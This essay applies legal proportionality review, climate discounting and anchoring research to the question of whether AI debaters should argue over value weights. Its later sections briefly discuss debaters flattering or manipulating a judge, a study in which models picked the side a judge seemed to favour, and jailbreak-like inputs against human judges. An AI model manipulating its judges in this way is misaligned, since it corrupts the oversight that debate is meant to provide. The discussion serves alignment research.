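### Checking the facts before weighing

Many constitutional courts use proportionality review to decide whether the state may restrict a right to serve another aim, such as public safety. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, developed the best-known theory of it. *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (Alexy, 2014) divides the review into three stages. The court first checks suitability, which means that the measure promotes its aim at all. It then checks necessity, which means that no milder measure would work about equally well. The court balances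 the right against the aim only if the measure passes both tests.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that a law requiring falconers to pass a shooting examination failed the first test, because shooting skills did nothing for the proper practice of falconry. A ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits failed the second test. The ban was meant to stop shoppers from mistaking the rabbits for chocolate, and a label would have done that just as well.

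Neither case required an exchange rate between values, because the state had an option that served one value better and the other no worse. In *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* (2003), Alexy adds that the necessity test is decisive only if the milder measure harms no third value. If labelling had put small confectioners out of business, the court would have had to balance the values.

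AI debate could adopt this order almost unchanged. An opponent can expose false claims about whether a measure works and whether a milder one would work as well. The debaters would argue over weights only after ruling out options that are useless or needlessly harsh.

### Alexy's weight formula

For the last stage, Alexy proposes a "Law of Balancing": the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. His weight formula makes this more exact. In a conflict between liberty (L) and safety (S), the weight of liberty in the particular case is

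(*I*ₗ × *W*ₗ × *R*ₗ) / (*I*ₛ × *W*ₛ × *R*ₛ).

*I*ₗ is how seriously the measure interferes with liberty, and *I*ₛ is how seriously safety would suffer without the measure. The *W* terms are the abstract weights of the two principles, apart from the facts of any case. The *R* terms are how reliable the factual assumptions are on each side. If the result is above 1, liberty prevails and the measure is unconstitutional, but if it is below 1, the measure stands.

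In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) grades interference as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and factual assumptions as certain (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼).

Suppose a law lets police search the phone of anyone who enters a railway station. Assume privacy and safety have equal abstract weight, the interference with privacy is certain, and, if the searches do prevent attacks, safety would suffer seriously without them. The table shows how the result depends on the other two judgments.

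| Interference with liberty | Evidence that searches prevent attacks | Weight of liberty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Plausible | 4 / (4 × ½) = 2 | Liberty prevails |
| Serious | Certain | 4 / 4 = 1 | Tie |
| Moderate | Plausible | 2 / (4 × ½) = 1 | Tie |
| Moderate | Certain | 2 / 4 = ½ | The law stands |

Better evidence can change the outcome, as in the first two rows. Once both sides agree on the facts, every *R* equals 1, so the result depends only on the grades and the abstract weights.

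Alexy also uses the formula to infer a court's unstated judgments from its verdict. When the German court upheld a ban on cannabis, it called the legislature's assumptions about the drug's dangers "maintainable", which corresponds to ½. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the denominator was at most 4 × ½ = 2. The court must therefore have considered the interference with liberty moderate at most, since a serious one would have given 4/2 = 2 and made the ban unconstitutional. Anyone who thinks that criminal punishment for using cannabis is a serious interference can see that this is the judgment to dispute.

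### What happens in a tie?

In another German case, the satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic army officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The constitutional court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. It thought "born murderer" did moderate harm at most, because the magazine had given other people similar joke titles, so free expression prevailed by at least 4 to 2. It found "cripple" humiliating and seriously harmful. That made the score 4 to 4, and the court let the award stand for that insult.

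A tie therefore favours whoever decided first. Here that was the lower court, but in a challenge to a statute it is the legislature. In Alexy's account, a tie leaves the state free to adopt the measure or do without it. According to *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, the usual definition of proportionality has the same effect, because a restriction fails only if the interference outweighs the benefit. The government does not have to show a net benefit.

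How often ties occur depends partly on the scale. With three grades on each side, three of the nine combinations are ties. Alexy also describes a scale with nine grades, from "very trivial" to "very serious", where nine of the 81 combinations are ties. The finer scale cuts the share of ties from a third to a ninth, and so takes some choices away from the legislature even though the laws and their effects are the same.

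These ties also differ from true equality. If the police could search only the past year's messages, the law would be slightly milder, but the interference might still count as serious, and the tie would then remain. If the options were exactly equal, that improvement would break the tie. Alexy's grades thus allow for unranked options, but the tie may persist only because the grades are coarse, so it doesn't show that the values themselves lack a finer ranking.

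An AI judge could similarly respond to a tie by declining to rank the options and passing the choice to someone else. But a constitutional court can do this because an elected legislature has already made the choice, and voters can remove that legislature. In debate training, the judge has no such body to defer to unless the developers provide one. If the rules gave every tie to the debater defending current policy, the system would learn to prefer current policy.

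### A line and a rock

The most famous objection to legal balancing comes from *Bendix Autolite Corp. v. Midwesco Enterprises, Inc., et al* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case that began with a dispute over a boiler. Ohio gave people four years to sue for breach of contract, but that period did not run for out-of-state companies unless they appointed an agent in Ohio, and appointing one exposed them to lawsuits there on unrelated matters. The majority held that this burden on interstate trade outweighed Ohio's interest in the rule.

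Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but not with the weighing. He thought the interests had no common measure, so comparing them was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

Much of Scalia's opinion is about missing facts. Nobody knew how many lawsuits the Ohio rule affected, so the burden that the majority called "significant" might have been negligible. A good debate could have helped with that. Scalia also didn't reject all balancing of unlike interests. He accepted that courts make similar judgments when the needs of the state conflict with individual liberty, and thought this was part of their job. He wanted Congress to weigh state interests against trade because the Constitution gives Congress responsibility for commerce between states. His famous remark is therefore weaker support than it may seem for the view that nobody can compare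 liberty with safety.

Alexy replies directly to the charge of incommensurability. An insult and an order to pay 12,000 marks in damages may have little in common, but a court compares how much each matters *for the constitution*. He thinks a shared point of view and a scale of any kind, even one with three grades, are enough to make the two commensurable.

This reply shows at most that the two things are comparable. The constitution supplies what Chang calls a covering consideration, a respect in which to compare them, but not a common unit. Niels Petersen makes this point in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*. Grades such as light and serious rank harms, but multiplying and dividing the grades requires a ratio scale, on which one harm can be exactly twice another. Petersen doubts that anyone could construct such a scale for constitutional values.

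The objection has little force against the simplest version of the formula. If only the two grades of interference matter, the same side wins whatever increasing numbers are used. But once the formula includes other terms, the spacing between the numbers matters, and judges who agree on every grade could reach different outcomes because they use different numbers. Suppose a law interferes seriously with a right of low abstract weight, and protects a principle of moderate abstract weight from moderate harm. With Alexy's values of 1, 2 and 4, the result is (4 × 1)/(2 × 2) = 1, a tie. If the grades were 1, 2 and 3, it would be ¾ and the law would stand. If they were 1, 2 and 5, it would be 1¼ and the law would fall.

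Alexy says the numbers only illustrate judgments, which people must justify with arguments. He prefers a doubling scale because he thinks rights become harder to override as interference with them gets worse. On the nine-grade version, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar butt gives liberty a weight of 256. The result seems sensible, but the reason for doubling is itself a view about weights, which a debater could dispute.

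Some legal scholars try to avoid the problem of comparing incommensurable values by comparing percentage changes instead. If a law advances one value by 20% and sets back the other by only 10%, they would uphold it. Petersen objects that this assumes the two values are equally important, and that nobody can say whether a ban on a film restricts artistic freedom by 30% or 50%.

Petersen nevertheless thinks that people weigh incommensurable values every day, and that legislators have to do so when they decide, for example, whether police may bug private homes. He thinks the more practical question is who should do the weighing. Critics of balancing would leave it to elected politicians, and the legal scholar Bernhard Schlink would have courts stop after the necessity test. Petersen replies that politicians sometimes neglect minorities or favour powerful lobbies, so courts need an effective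 way to check them.

*On Apples and Oranges*, a published reply to Petersen, distinguishes radical scepticism about balancing from radical optimism and from a moderate thesis between them. The German cases fit the moderate view best. The court called it "obvious" that tobacco companies must print health warnings, since the interference with their business was light and the danger of smoking was great. The court didn't need an exact scale to decide this. But in the phone-search case, the outcome depends on whether the interference counts as serious or moderate.

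Debaters would have good reason to fight over that label, but they could at least use arguments a judge can check, such as how courts have graded similar searches or what people keep on their phones. The grades thus replace one vague dispute about liberty and safety with several narrower ones. But a debater who persuades the judge to apply the label "serious" may win the whole debate without defending the weight attached to it.

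### What goes into a discount rate

Greenhouse gases emitted today will do harm for centuries, while the cost of avoiding them falls mainly on people alive now. Economists compare the two by discounting, which means giving a dollar of future benefit less weight than a dollar today. A common formula for the annual discount rate is

*r* = δ + η*g*.

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In the standard model, an extra dollar for someone with consumption *c* is worth *c*^(−η). If that person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2. δ (delta) reduces the weight of future welfare just because it is in the future.

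Future growth is a factual question, although nobody can forecast it reliably for a century. Choosing η is mostly a question of weights, because η determines how much a gain to poorer people counts relative to a gain to richer ones.

Delta can combine a weight with an estimate of extinction risk. The economist Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the UK government in 2006, thought that people's welfare should count equally whenever they live. He set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the possibility that humanity might not survive to benefit. As an annual risk of extinction, 0.1% implies a 90.5% chance of surviving a century, while 1.5% implies only a 22% chance. Few people who use 1.5% are that pessimistic about extinction, so most of their figure must be a weight.

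### Stern against Nordhaus

In his main calculation, Stern set η at 1 and assumed long-run growth of 1.3% a year, which gives a discount rate of 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2 in the 2007 version of his climate model. Nordhaus made his own growth forecasts, but combining his weights with Stern's growth rate isolates the effect of the weights and gives a discount rate of 1.5 + 2 × 1.3 = 4.1%.

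Over a century, that difference is enormous. The present value of $1,000 of damage in 100 years is $1,000/(1 + *r*)¹⁰⁰.

| δ | η | Discount rate with 1.3% growth | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $249 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 2.8% | $63 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2.7% | $70 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 4.1% | $18 |

Suppose preventing this damage would cost $100 today. The break-even discount rate is about 2.3%, so prevention is worthwhile under Stern's weights but not under Nordhaus's. The two middle rows show that changing either weight alone reverses Stern's answer. The popular summary, that Stern cared about future generations and Nordhaus discounted them, covers only one of the two weights they disagreed about.

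A high η expresses a strong concern for equality, because it gives extra weight to gains for people who have less. It reduces the weight of future damage only on the assumption that future people will be richer. If climate change or anything else made them poorer than we are, *g* would be negative and a high η would increase the weight of harm to them.

Nordhaus defended his weights by arguing that a discount rate should be consistent with the returns people actually earn on investments. At 4.1%, $18 invested today would grow to $1,000 in a century, and $100 would grow to more than $5,500. Spending $100 to spare our descendants $1,000 of damage would therefore be a poor way to help them.

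This argument is strong if someone would actually invest the $100 and pass on the proceeds. If people would spend it on themselves, those who suffer the damage gain nothing. Market returns also reflect the choices of people alive now, not of those born in the next century. Like a survey of residents about policing, they show what some people prefer, and the judge still has to decide how much authority those preferences have.

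Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, adds that many discussions of discounting contain serious analytical errors, partly because they give too little attention to the size of the possible damage and overlook problems with market information. The formula works for small changes to a given growth path. Severe climate change could alter the path itself, and an economist would then have to compare whole futures rather than apply one discount rate to them.

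Stern's weights had awkward implications too. Partha Dasgupta, an economist at Cambridge, pointed out that they seem to require people today to save almost everything they earn. In a simple economy where capital always returns 4%, the best growth rate of consumption is (4 − δ)/η. To achieve it, people must save a share of their income equal to that rate divided by 4. Stern's weights give 3.9/4, or 97.5%, and Nordhaus's give 1.25/4, or about 31%. The model leaves out a great deal, including technological progress, so a defender of Stern can reject the exact figure. But someone who finds the implication absurd has a reason to doubt the weights, whatever their view of climate policy.

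AI debaters can't look up the correct η, but each can show what the other's weights would imply elsewhere, which is probably the most useful lesson they could take from the dispute. With an η of 2, an extra dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone with a tenth of another person's consumption as it is to that richer person. A debater who uses an η of 2 to play down future damage should be ready to accept what it implies about foreign aid.

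The two sides can also test how much of their dispute is about weights by swapping weights. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his own model, the recommended carbon tax rose roughly tenfold. The rest of the model was unchanged, so the increase came from the weights rather than from any disagreement about the climate.

### What economists choose when asked

Economists are less divided than this dispute suggests. Martin Weitzman surveyed more than 2,000 of them for *Gamma Discounting* (2001) and found an average discount rate of about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 specialists and found a median rate of 2%. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and about nine in ten were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%.

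The specialists disagreed more about the inputs to the discount rate. Their most common value for δ was zero, the median was 0.5%, and the average was 1.1%. Most did not recommend the rate that the simple formula would give from their own answers. People can agree on a policy figure while disagreeing about the reasons for it, and if they had to settle the reasons first, the debate might never finish.

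The apparent agreement also covers a wide range of discount rates. At 1%, the $1,000 of damage counts as $370 today, while at 3% it counts as only $52. A $100 project to prevent that damage would therefore pass at 1% and fail at 3%. A survey of specialists is good evidence of which weights informed people find defensible, but it can't show that their training makes them better judges of how much future people matter.

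Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's formal analysis, which relied on a very low discount rate, but argued that economists are much less sure than they appear about which rate to use. Accounting for that uncertainty can lead to a rate below the midpoint. Someone who thinks 1.4% and 4.1% equally likely to be right might average the rates, which gives 2.75% and values the damage at $66. Averaging the two *values*, $249 and $18, gives about $134, which corresponds to a rate of only 2%. The $100 project passes only under the second method. Weitzman had shown in earlier work that averaging the values makes the low rates dominate in the long run, because high rates soon reduce future values to almost nothing.

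Stern and Nordhaus both measured present and future welfare on the same scale, by converting them into consumption. They disagreed about how to weight the two, but both assumed there was a weight to find or choose. Their dispute is therefore a better model for debates about the welfare of people now and later than for debates about liberty and safety.

Even in climate economics, some values were hard to put on a common scale. Stern's team had reservations about expressing damage to health and nature as lost income. In its baseline climate scenario, counting this damage raised the estimated cost of climate change from 5% to 10.9% of consumption, now and forever. A judge given only the $1,000 figure would not see that someone had already weighed unlike things to produce it.

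### A price for each day of pain

In a personal injury trial, the jury may have to decide how much money would compensate someone for years of pain. Lawyers for the injured person sometimes suggest a daily rate and multiply it by the number of days of pain. At $20 a day, thirty years of pain comes to $219,000. US courts disagree about whether lawyers may do this.

In *Botta v. Brunner* (1958), the New Jersey Supreme Court prohibited lawyers from suggesting a daily rate for pain to the jury. Pain has no market price, so the court thought a daily rate had no basis in the evidence and would give the jury an illusion of precision. In *Beagle v. Vasold* (1966), the California Supreme Court allowed the practice. The jury has to turn pain into money somehow, and the court saw a daily rate as one way to reach a reasonable figure, with the other side free to criticise it. New Jersey's court rules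 now take a middle course, letting lawyers suggest that jurors think in units of time as long as the lawyers don't attach a sum to each unit.

Each court identified a real problem. Jurors can easily check the arithmetic that leads from $20 to $219,000, which may keep them from noticing that nothing supports the $20. But when a court bars any mention of a figure, jurors have to find their own, and nobody can challenge how they did it.

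### The more a lawyer asks for

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just heard. Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein tested its effect on damages awards in *The More You Ask For, the More You Get* (1996). Students read about a woman who blamed her contraceptive pills for her ovarian cancer and was suing her health plan. Only the amount she requested varied between students.

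| Amount requested | Average award |
|---|---|
| $100 | about $990 |
| $20,000 | about $36,000 |
| $5 million | about $440,000 |
| $1 billion | about $490,000 |

The amount requested greatly affected the award, although it contained no information about the plaintiff's illness. The effect levelled off at high amounts, but even an absurd request did not backfire. Asking for $1 billion instead of $5 million raised the average award by only about a tenth.

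The way a lawyer expresses the request can matter as well. Bradley McAuliff and Bornstein compared several versions of the same request in *All Anchors Are Not Created Equal* (2010). Their 180 jury-eligible participants read about a person who had been in pain for two years. Some saw a request for $175,000, and others saw nearly the same total expressed as $10 an hour, $240 a day or $7,300 a month. Awards were higher with the hourly rate or the lump sum than with the monthly rate or no request. A rule that treated every daily or hourly rate as more dangerous than a total would therefore overlook the lump sum's effect.

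Legal training does not reliably keep judges from being swayed by an irrelevant number. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave US magistrate judges a case about a man badly injured by a truck. Some of the judges also read that the defendant had asked for dismissal, arguing that the claim fell short of the court's $75,000 minimum, which was plainly wrong given the man's injuries. These judges awarded an average of $882,000, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among the others.

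These experiments are strong evidence that a suggested number can change how much weight people give to something that has no price. They also resemble AI debate more closely than the other two cases in one respect, because an advocate who wants to win chooses the number. If Alice tells the judge that a reasonable person would count one assault as 20 wrongful stops, the judge may settle on a higher rate than before, even after rejecting her number.

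Anchoring may have a smaller effect in a debate. The participants in these experiments did not hear an opponent propose a rival number and explain what was wrong with the first. They also had to choose a sum of money on a scale with no upper limit, whereas a debate judge may only have to decide whether a rate is above or below the break-even point. If the judge is confident that the rate is well above that point, even considerable anchoring can leave the verdict unchanged. Anchoring is much more likely to change the verdict when the judge's permissible weights lie on both sides of the point, and two rival numbers might then favour whichever debater named the more extreme one.

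## Should debaters argue over the weights or leave them to the judge?

Once Alice and Bob have settled the facts about the cameras and the patrols, they can also agree that the break-even rate is 3.5 wrongful stops per assault. A developer then has to decide whether to end the debate there. Alice could argue that an assault is worse than 3.5 wrongful stops, and Bob that it isn't, or the rules could bar both arguments and leave the weighing to the judge. US courts split over a similar question when lawyers wanted to suggest a dollar amount for each day of pain.

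### Why let them argue?

People often give reasons for weights. Bob might say that a wrongful stop is something the city does to a resident, while an assault is something it fails to prevent, and that a government should count its own wrongs more heavily. Alice might reply that the difference means little to the victim, and that a city with a police force has taken on a duty to protect people. Neither has added a fact about what would happen under either plan, but a judge who had never considered Bob's distinction could sensibly move from a rate of 5 to a rate of 3 after hearing it. If the rules kept it out, the judge would have to choose without hearing a good argument.

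A debater can also point out a conflict between the judge's verdicts that the judge might never notice alone. Suppose that last year the same judge approved police searches outside nightclubs, which prevented 20 assaults and caused 90 wrongful stops. That was the better choice only if an assault counts for at least 90/20, or 4.5, stops. If the judge now leans towards the patrols, which are the better choice only if an assault counts for at most 3.5 stops, Alice can argue that one of the two verdicts must be wrong unless the cases differ. Bob might reply that they do differ, because people who go to a nightclub expect searches and can stay away, whereas nobody can avoid every street with a camera. Alice can then test whether the judge would accept that distinction in other cases.

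Leaving weights out of the debate also leaves the judge's existing weights in place. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes this point about constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow principles written in ordinary language. Telling a model to be helpful and harmless doesn't tell it how to weigh the two when they conflict. It still learns some way of doing so during training, and even its designers can't see what it is. An AI judge told to be objective likewise learns weights that its designers can't see, and training will pass them on to other systems even if debaters never mention them.

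This last argument is weaker than the others because a developer could measure the judge's rate without the debaters' help. Someone still has to argue that the rate is reasonable, but that person doesn't have to be a debater who gains from the answer.

### Reflective equilibrium

"Reflective equilibrium" is John Rawls's term for the result of working back and forth between judgements about particular cases and general principles, revising whichever seems less secure until they fit together. In the "wide" version, a person also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. Alice's use of the nightclub verdict is one step in this process.

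In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell use "reflective equilibrium" for the judgements a person would reach if they had learned to avoid their own biases, had access to all the knowledge in the world and could think for as long as they liked. An aligned system would give the answers this person would give, and debate is one way of trying to approximate them. Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from many brain areas and only partly from reasoning. They also expect individuals and cultures to go on disagreeing after they reach it.

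Debate seems well suited to the search, since each debater has a motive to find conflicts among the judge's views. Alice will mention only the conflicts that help her, but Bob will bring up the others if the two are well matched.

Consistency among verdicts is a weak requirement. A judge who counts an assault as 10 stops in every case is as consistent as one who counts it as 4. The order of the arguments could matter too. A judge who first hears Bob's distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it may revise several older verdicts to suit it and settle at 3. Another judge who started with the same views but heard Alice first might settle at 5, and both sets of verdicts would be coherent.

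*Justice After Identity* (2026) proposes using language models for a computational version of wide reflective equilibrium. It also warns that models may produce polished reconciliations where people still disagree, or offer safe generalities that avoid deciding whose interests must give way. A model that recommends "a balanced rate of four" may have found a coherent position, or it may have picked a number between 2 and 6. The judge could ask which earlier verdicts the recommended rate would overturn, and why those should be given up rather than others.

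### Making the norms more specific

In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), the philosopher Henry Richardson offered an alternative to weighing. He thought that people who only balance one norm against another cannot explain why one prevailed. He proposed making the norms more specific instead, by adding details such as where, when, by what means or for whom. Following the narrower norm must still be a way of following the original. A specification is reasonable if it fits the person's other norms better than its rivals do, which is a use of reflective equilibrium.

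In the camera case, the city might start from the norm "protect residents from assault". A debater could specify it as "protect residents from assault, using face recognition only to look for people wanted for violent crimes". Suppose the debaters investigate this new plan and agree that the restricted cameras would prevent 60 more assaults than the patrols and cause 100 more wrongful stops. The break-even rate is now 100/60, or about 1.7, which is below every permissible rate from 2 to 6. The restricted cameras are therefore better than the patrols at every permissible rate, so nobody has to choose one.

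But Bob could specify the same norm as "protect residents from assault without scanning the faces of people whom nobody suspects", and that version supports the patrols. Richardson would ask which version fits the city's other norms. Critics of this approach suspect that people choose the version that gives the result they had already reached by weighing, and nothing in the method prevents this. Specification still gives the judge of a debate more to test than a bare claim that an assault counts as four stops. The judge can apply Bob's version to speed cameras, airport security and shop security footage, and check whether its implications are acceptable.

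### What if there is nothing to lie about?

The main argument for leaving weights to the judge is that debate relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute, and a claim about weights may involve no fact to lie about. If Alice says that an assault is as bad as 20 wrongful stops, Bob can't use a police report to prove her wrong. He can give reasons for a lower number, and she can answer them, but they can't narrow the dispute to something the judge can simply check, so the winner may just be the better speaker.

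The best reply is that many arguments about weights contain claims a judge can check. Alice may be wrong about what the nightclub verdict implied, or about what a rate of 20 would require elsewhere. At that rate, the city should accept 1,900 extra wrongful stops to prevent 100 assaults, and Bob can ask whether the judge would really approve such a plan. Economists tested each other's discount rates in a similar way. These checks can expose inconsistency, but they don't protect against a debater who builds a consistent case from a bad starting point.

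Debaters may also flatter or manipulate the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models often chose the side that a described judge seemed likely to favour. A debater who can argue about weights could go further and tell a judge who admires toughness that serious people don't worry about a few minutes with a police officer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges, particularly on questions with known answers. If rhetoric moves a judge's rate from 3 to 4, though, there is no known answer to check the new rate against.

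Adding judges may not help much. In a comment on Irving's post about judges' errors, Roger Dearnaley distinguished errors that are mostly random from those caused by manipulation, which can be predictable and all in one direction. A large panel would average out the effects of tiredness, but if Alice has found a phrase that makes almost everyone care less about wrongful stops, averaging won't remove that bias.

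There is some evidence that opponents can limit this kind of damage when the answer is checkable. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a deliberately weakened judge did better when Alice could answer Bob's criticism. With that extra turn, training reached nearly the same accuracy as with the stronger judge and no extra turn. But in mathematics, a good rebuttal exposes a real mistake. It is much less clear what an extra turn would expose in an argument about how bad it is to be stopped by the police.

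A ban on arguing over weights would not stop manipulation either, since Alice could still choose which of the agreed facts to emphasise. The ban would then help her, because Bob could not point this out without discussing weights himself. Any ban should therefore let debaters object to how the other side presents the agreed facts.

Another objection is that the people who will live with the choice should make it. Residents of the city will suffer the assaults or the wrongful stops, and two AI systems competing for a reward have no standing to tell them how much each should matter. This is a good reason to care who the judge is, but a weaker reason to keep arguments from the judge, since voters and legislators often listen to advocates and still decide for themselves. And if the judge is a language model at an AI company, the residents don't get to choose the weights even when the debaters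 are barred from arguing over them.

### Is moral deliberation part of debate's job?

Researchers disagreed about this in May 2025, after the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) posted the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues on the forum LessWrong. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements, but commenters soon raised them.

Wei Dai opened the exchange with the worry that debaters would push human judges, or the models that simulate them, into unfamiliar situations. People use philosophy to cope with unfamiliar questions, but philosophy is slow and may be hard for a machine to learn. A judge might answer in confusion, or one debater might find an unusual input that works on a person the way a jailbreak works on a language model.

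Irving broadly agreed. He hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when the questions in a debate differ too much from those that people normally answer well. He also suggested that researchers could formalise part of a subject, have people check the formal version, and then rely on it so that people have fewer questions to answer.

Dai objected that formal solutions to philosophical problems have often looked good and then turned out to be flawed. Irving compared them with Newtonian physics, which is wrong at the limits but useful across a wide range. Dai answered that nobody can say exactly where the philosophical theories are right, and that an AI system restricted to Newtonian physics would do badly against an adversary. Dai added that human philosophy depends on the path it takes, because people accept mistaken arguments and are then hard to talk out of them, so it probably can't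 withstand much pressure from systems trying to influence it.

Irving answered that people may recognise the limits of a theory before they have a better one. Debaters could then argue that the theory isn't reliable for a particular question, and the system would decline to answer. This would leave some of the AI system's knowledge unused, and Irving accepted that this approach works only if going without that knowledge doesn't harm people.

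Martín Soto, a technical adviser at the institute according to SCAI's *Martin Soto* (2025), then distinguished questions whose true answer is hard to find from questions that have no true answer, where people have to deliberate about what they want. He put ethics squarely in the second group. He shared the worry that humanity could lose most of the future's value by choosing the wrong way to deliberate, but called this problem "totally orthogonal" to getting debate to work in the technical sense that the institute's team cares about.

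Soto's division suits the sketch, whose developers would ask only about AI research, but it is harder to maintain for policy questions. The verdict in a debate over the cameras depends on weights, even if its designers don't consider weights part of the job, and training then spreads those weights. Soto also assumes that there is no hidden ranking of the two plans, an assumption many philosophers reject. If there is one, the camera case belongs with the questions whose answers are hard to find. Dai's worry about path dependence applies on either view, since a debate might lead a judge away from a true answer, or into a way of deliberating that the judge would have rejected at the start.

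Another commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would convey subtle truths to a judge, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war" instead. A member of the team replied that they were unsure too, but thought honesty had a better chance in recursive debate, which breaks arguments into smaller claims. One inconsistency or manipulative move can then lose the game, when it would otherwise go unnoticed among many claims. This helps most when the judge can recognise an inconsistency, so it is a better reason to let debaters argue about whether weights are consistent than to let them argue freely.

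### Rules between silence and open argument

A developer can choose a rule that falls between these extremes. The table applies five such rules to the original plans, with 80 assaults against 280 stops.

| Rule | What the debaters may argue about | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| State only the break-even rate | Whether the rate is 3.5 | Depends on the judge's own rate |
| Argue from the judge's commitments | What the judge's earlier verdicts imply | Cameras, if the nightclub verdict stands |
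| Fix a rate of 4 beforehand | The facts alone | Cameras, by 40 stops |
| Give a conditional verdict | Whether the rate is 3.5 | Cameras above 3.5, patrols below it |
| Allow "undetermined" | Which rates are permissible | Undetermined if the range is 2 to 6 |

If the debaters may state only the break-even rate, they have little room to manipulate the judge by talking about weights. They can check each other's division, and the judge only has to decide whether an assault is worse than 3.5 wrongful stops. But the rule does nothing to improve a bad judge. A judge who thinks one assault is as bad as 10 wrongful stops will choose the cameras, and nobody will ask the judge to justify that rate.

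If debaters may argue about the weights only from the judge's own commitments, they can criticize more, and most of their claims can still be checked. Alice may cite the nightclub verdict, but may not introduce a new theory of what the state owes to victims. The rule works less well when the judge's past verdicts conflict. Suppose the judge also rejected a scheme that would have prevented 30 assaults but caused 90 wrongful stops, which implies that the judge considers one assault no worse than 3 wrongful stops. Alice will cite the nightclub verdict and Bob will cite the rejected scheme. They can prove that the judge must give up one verdict or find a relevant difference between the cases, but the rule bars new reasons that might help the judge choose. It also makes it hard to criticize verdicts that are bad but consistent with each other.

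If the city council fixes a rate of 4 before the debate, neither debater can change it, and every district gets the same treatment. Spizzirri has the most developed objection to fixing weights in advance. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri argues that liberty and safety have no correct weights to discover. A system can keep a list of options that do well on different values, but to act it must pick one, whether by using a hidden weighting, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person. A rule for resolving such conflicts doesn't help, because people disagree about those rules for the same reasons, and a further rule for choosing among them would raise the problem again.

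Spizzirri also argues that a fixed statement of values goes out of date because the system itself changes the world. For example, a system required to obtain users' consent might become so good at winning their trust that they approve things they would once have refused. Similarly, in the camera case, if officers start following people after a false match instead of stopping them, wrongful stops will fall but the intrusion may be just as bad. The rate of 4 will still be in force, but the city will be counting the wrong thing. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise separates the problem of deciding what the target should be from the problem that the target changes over time.

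These are good reasons to distrust a permanent rate, but they are less convincing against a rate that the council reviews every year. Spizzirri replies that regular updates only replace one fixed target with a newer one, and favours systems whose values keep developing as they interact with people. But Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool under outside supervision, and an adviser on police cameras could be such a tool. Letting values keep developing also gives persuasive systems more chances to influence the values they are supposed to follow, which is the danger that Dai described.

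With a conditional verdict, the judge doesn't have to choose a rate. The judge rewards whichever debater gives the more accurate condition, such as "choose the cameras if preventing an assault counts for more than 3.5 wrongful stops". This turns a question about values into one with a correct answer, so a developer can train on it in the ordinary way. Conditions become more complicated as values are added. If the judge also counts the loss of privacy as 100 wrongful stops, the break-even rate rises to 380/80, or 4.75, and the full answer has to give the threshold for every permissible weight on privacy. Somebody also has to choose the rate eventually. Spizzirri objects that asking a person every time doesn't scale, but a council could choose a rate once and apply it to hundreds of conditional verdicts.

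Allowing a verdict of "undetermined" resembles a safeguard for facts in UK AISI's sketch, where the protocol returns no answer if small changes in the debaters' probability estimates would affect the result too much. For values, however, whether the verdict is "undetermined" depends on the range of weights considered.

Suppose Alice persuades the judge that no reasonable person could think an assault is only as bad as two or three wrongful stops, and the judge raises the lower limit from 2 to 4 while leaving the upper limit at 6. The cameras now lead by 4 × 80 − 280 = 40 stops at the bottom of the range and by 200 at the top, so they win at every permissible rate. Any lower limit above 3.5 would have been enough. Alice has turned an undetermined case into a victory by ruling out rates at which she would lose, without changing any facts or having to say which rate is correct.

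Bob can do the same with the upper limit. If he persuades the judge to lower it from 6 to 3 and keep the lower limit of 2, the patrols win at every remaining rate. Arguments about which rates are reasonable are therefore arguments about weights, even when the debaters present them as a preliminary matter. A rule that bans one kind of argument and allows the other will mostly change the words debaters use.

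The conditional verdict seems the best default because the debaters can prove it and it shows the judge exactly where the values matter. The range needs argument too, but it would be better to argue about it separately, before anyone knows the break-even rates of future cases. An advocate who didn't know whether the next break-even rate would be 3.5 or 12 would have less reason to push a limit just past the rate needed to win.

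### Whose weights count?

Suppose that instead of one judge, five judges accept the same facts but use rates of 2, 3, 3, 5 and 6 stops per assault. Three of the five rates are below 3.5, so a majority vote chooses the patrols. The average rate is 3.8, so a developer who averages the rates first will choose the cameras. If the developer instead converts the rates to assaults per stop and averages those, the result is about 0.307, or about 3.3 stops per assault, which favors the patrols again. The judges' views are the same in all three cases, so the outcome depends on how the developer combines them.

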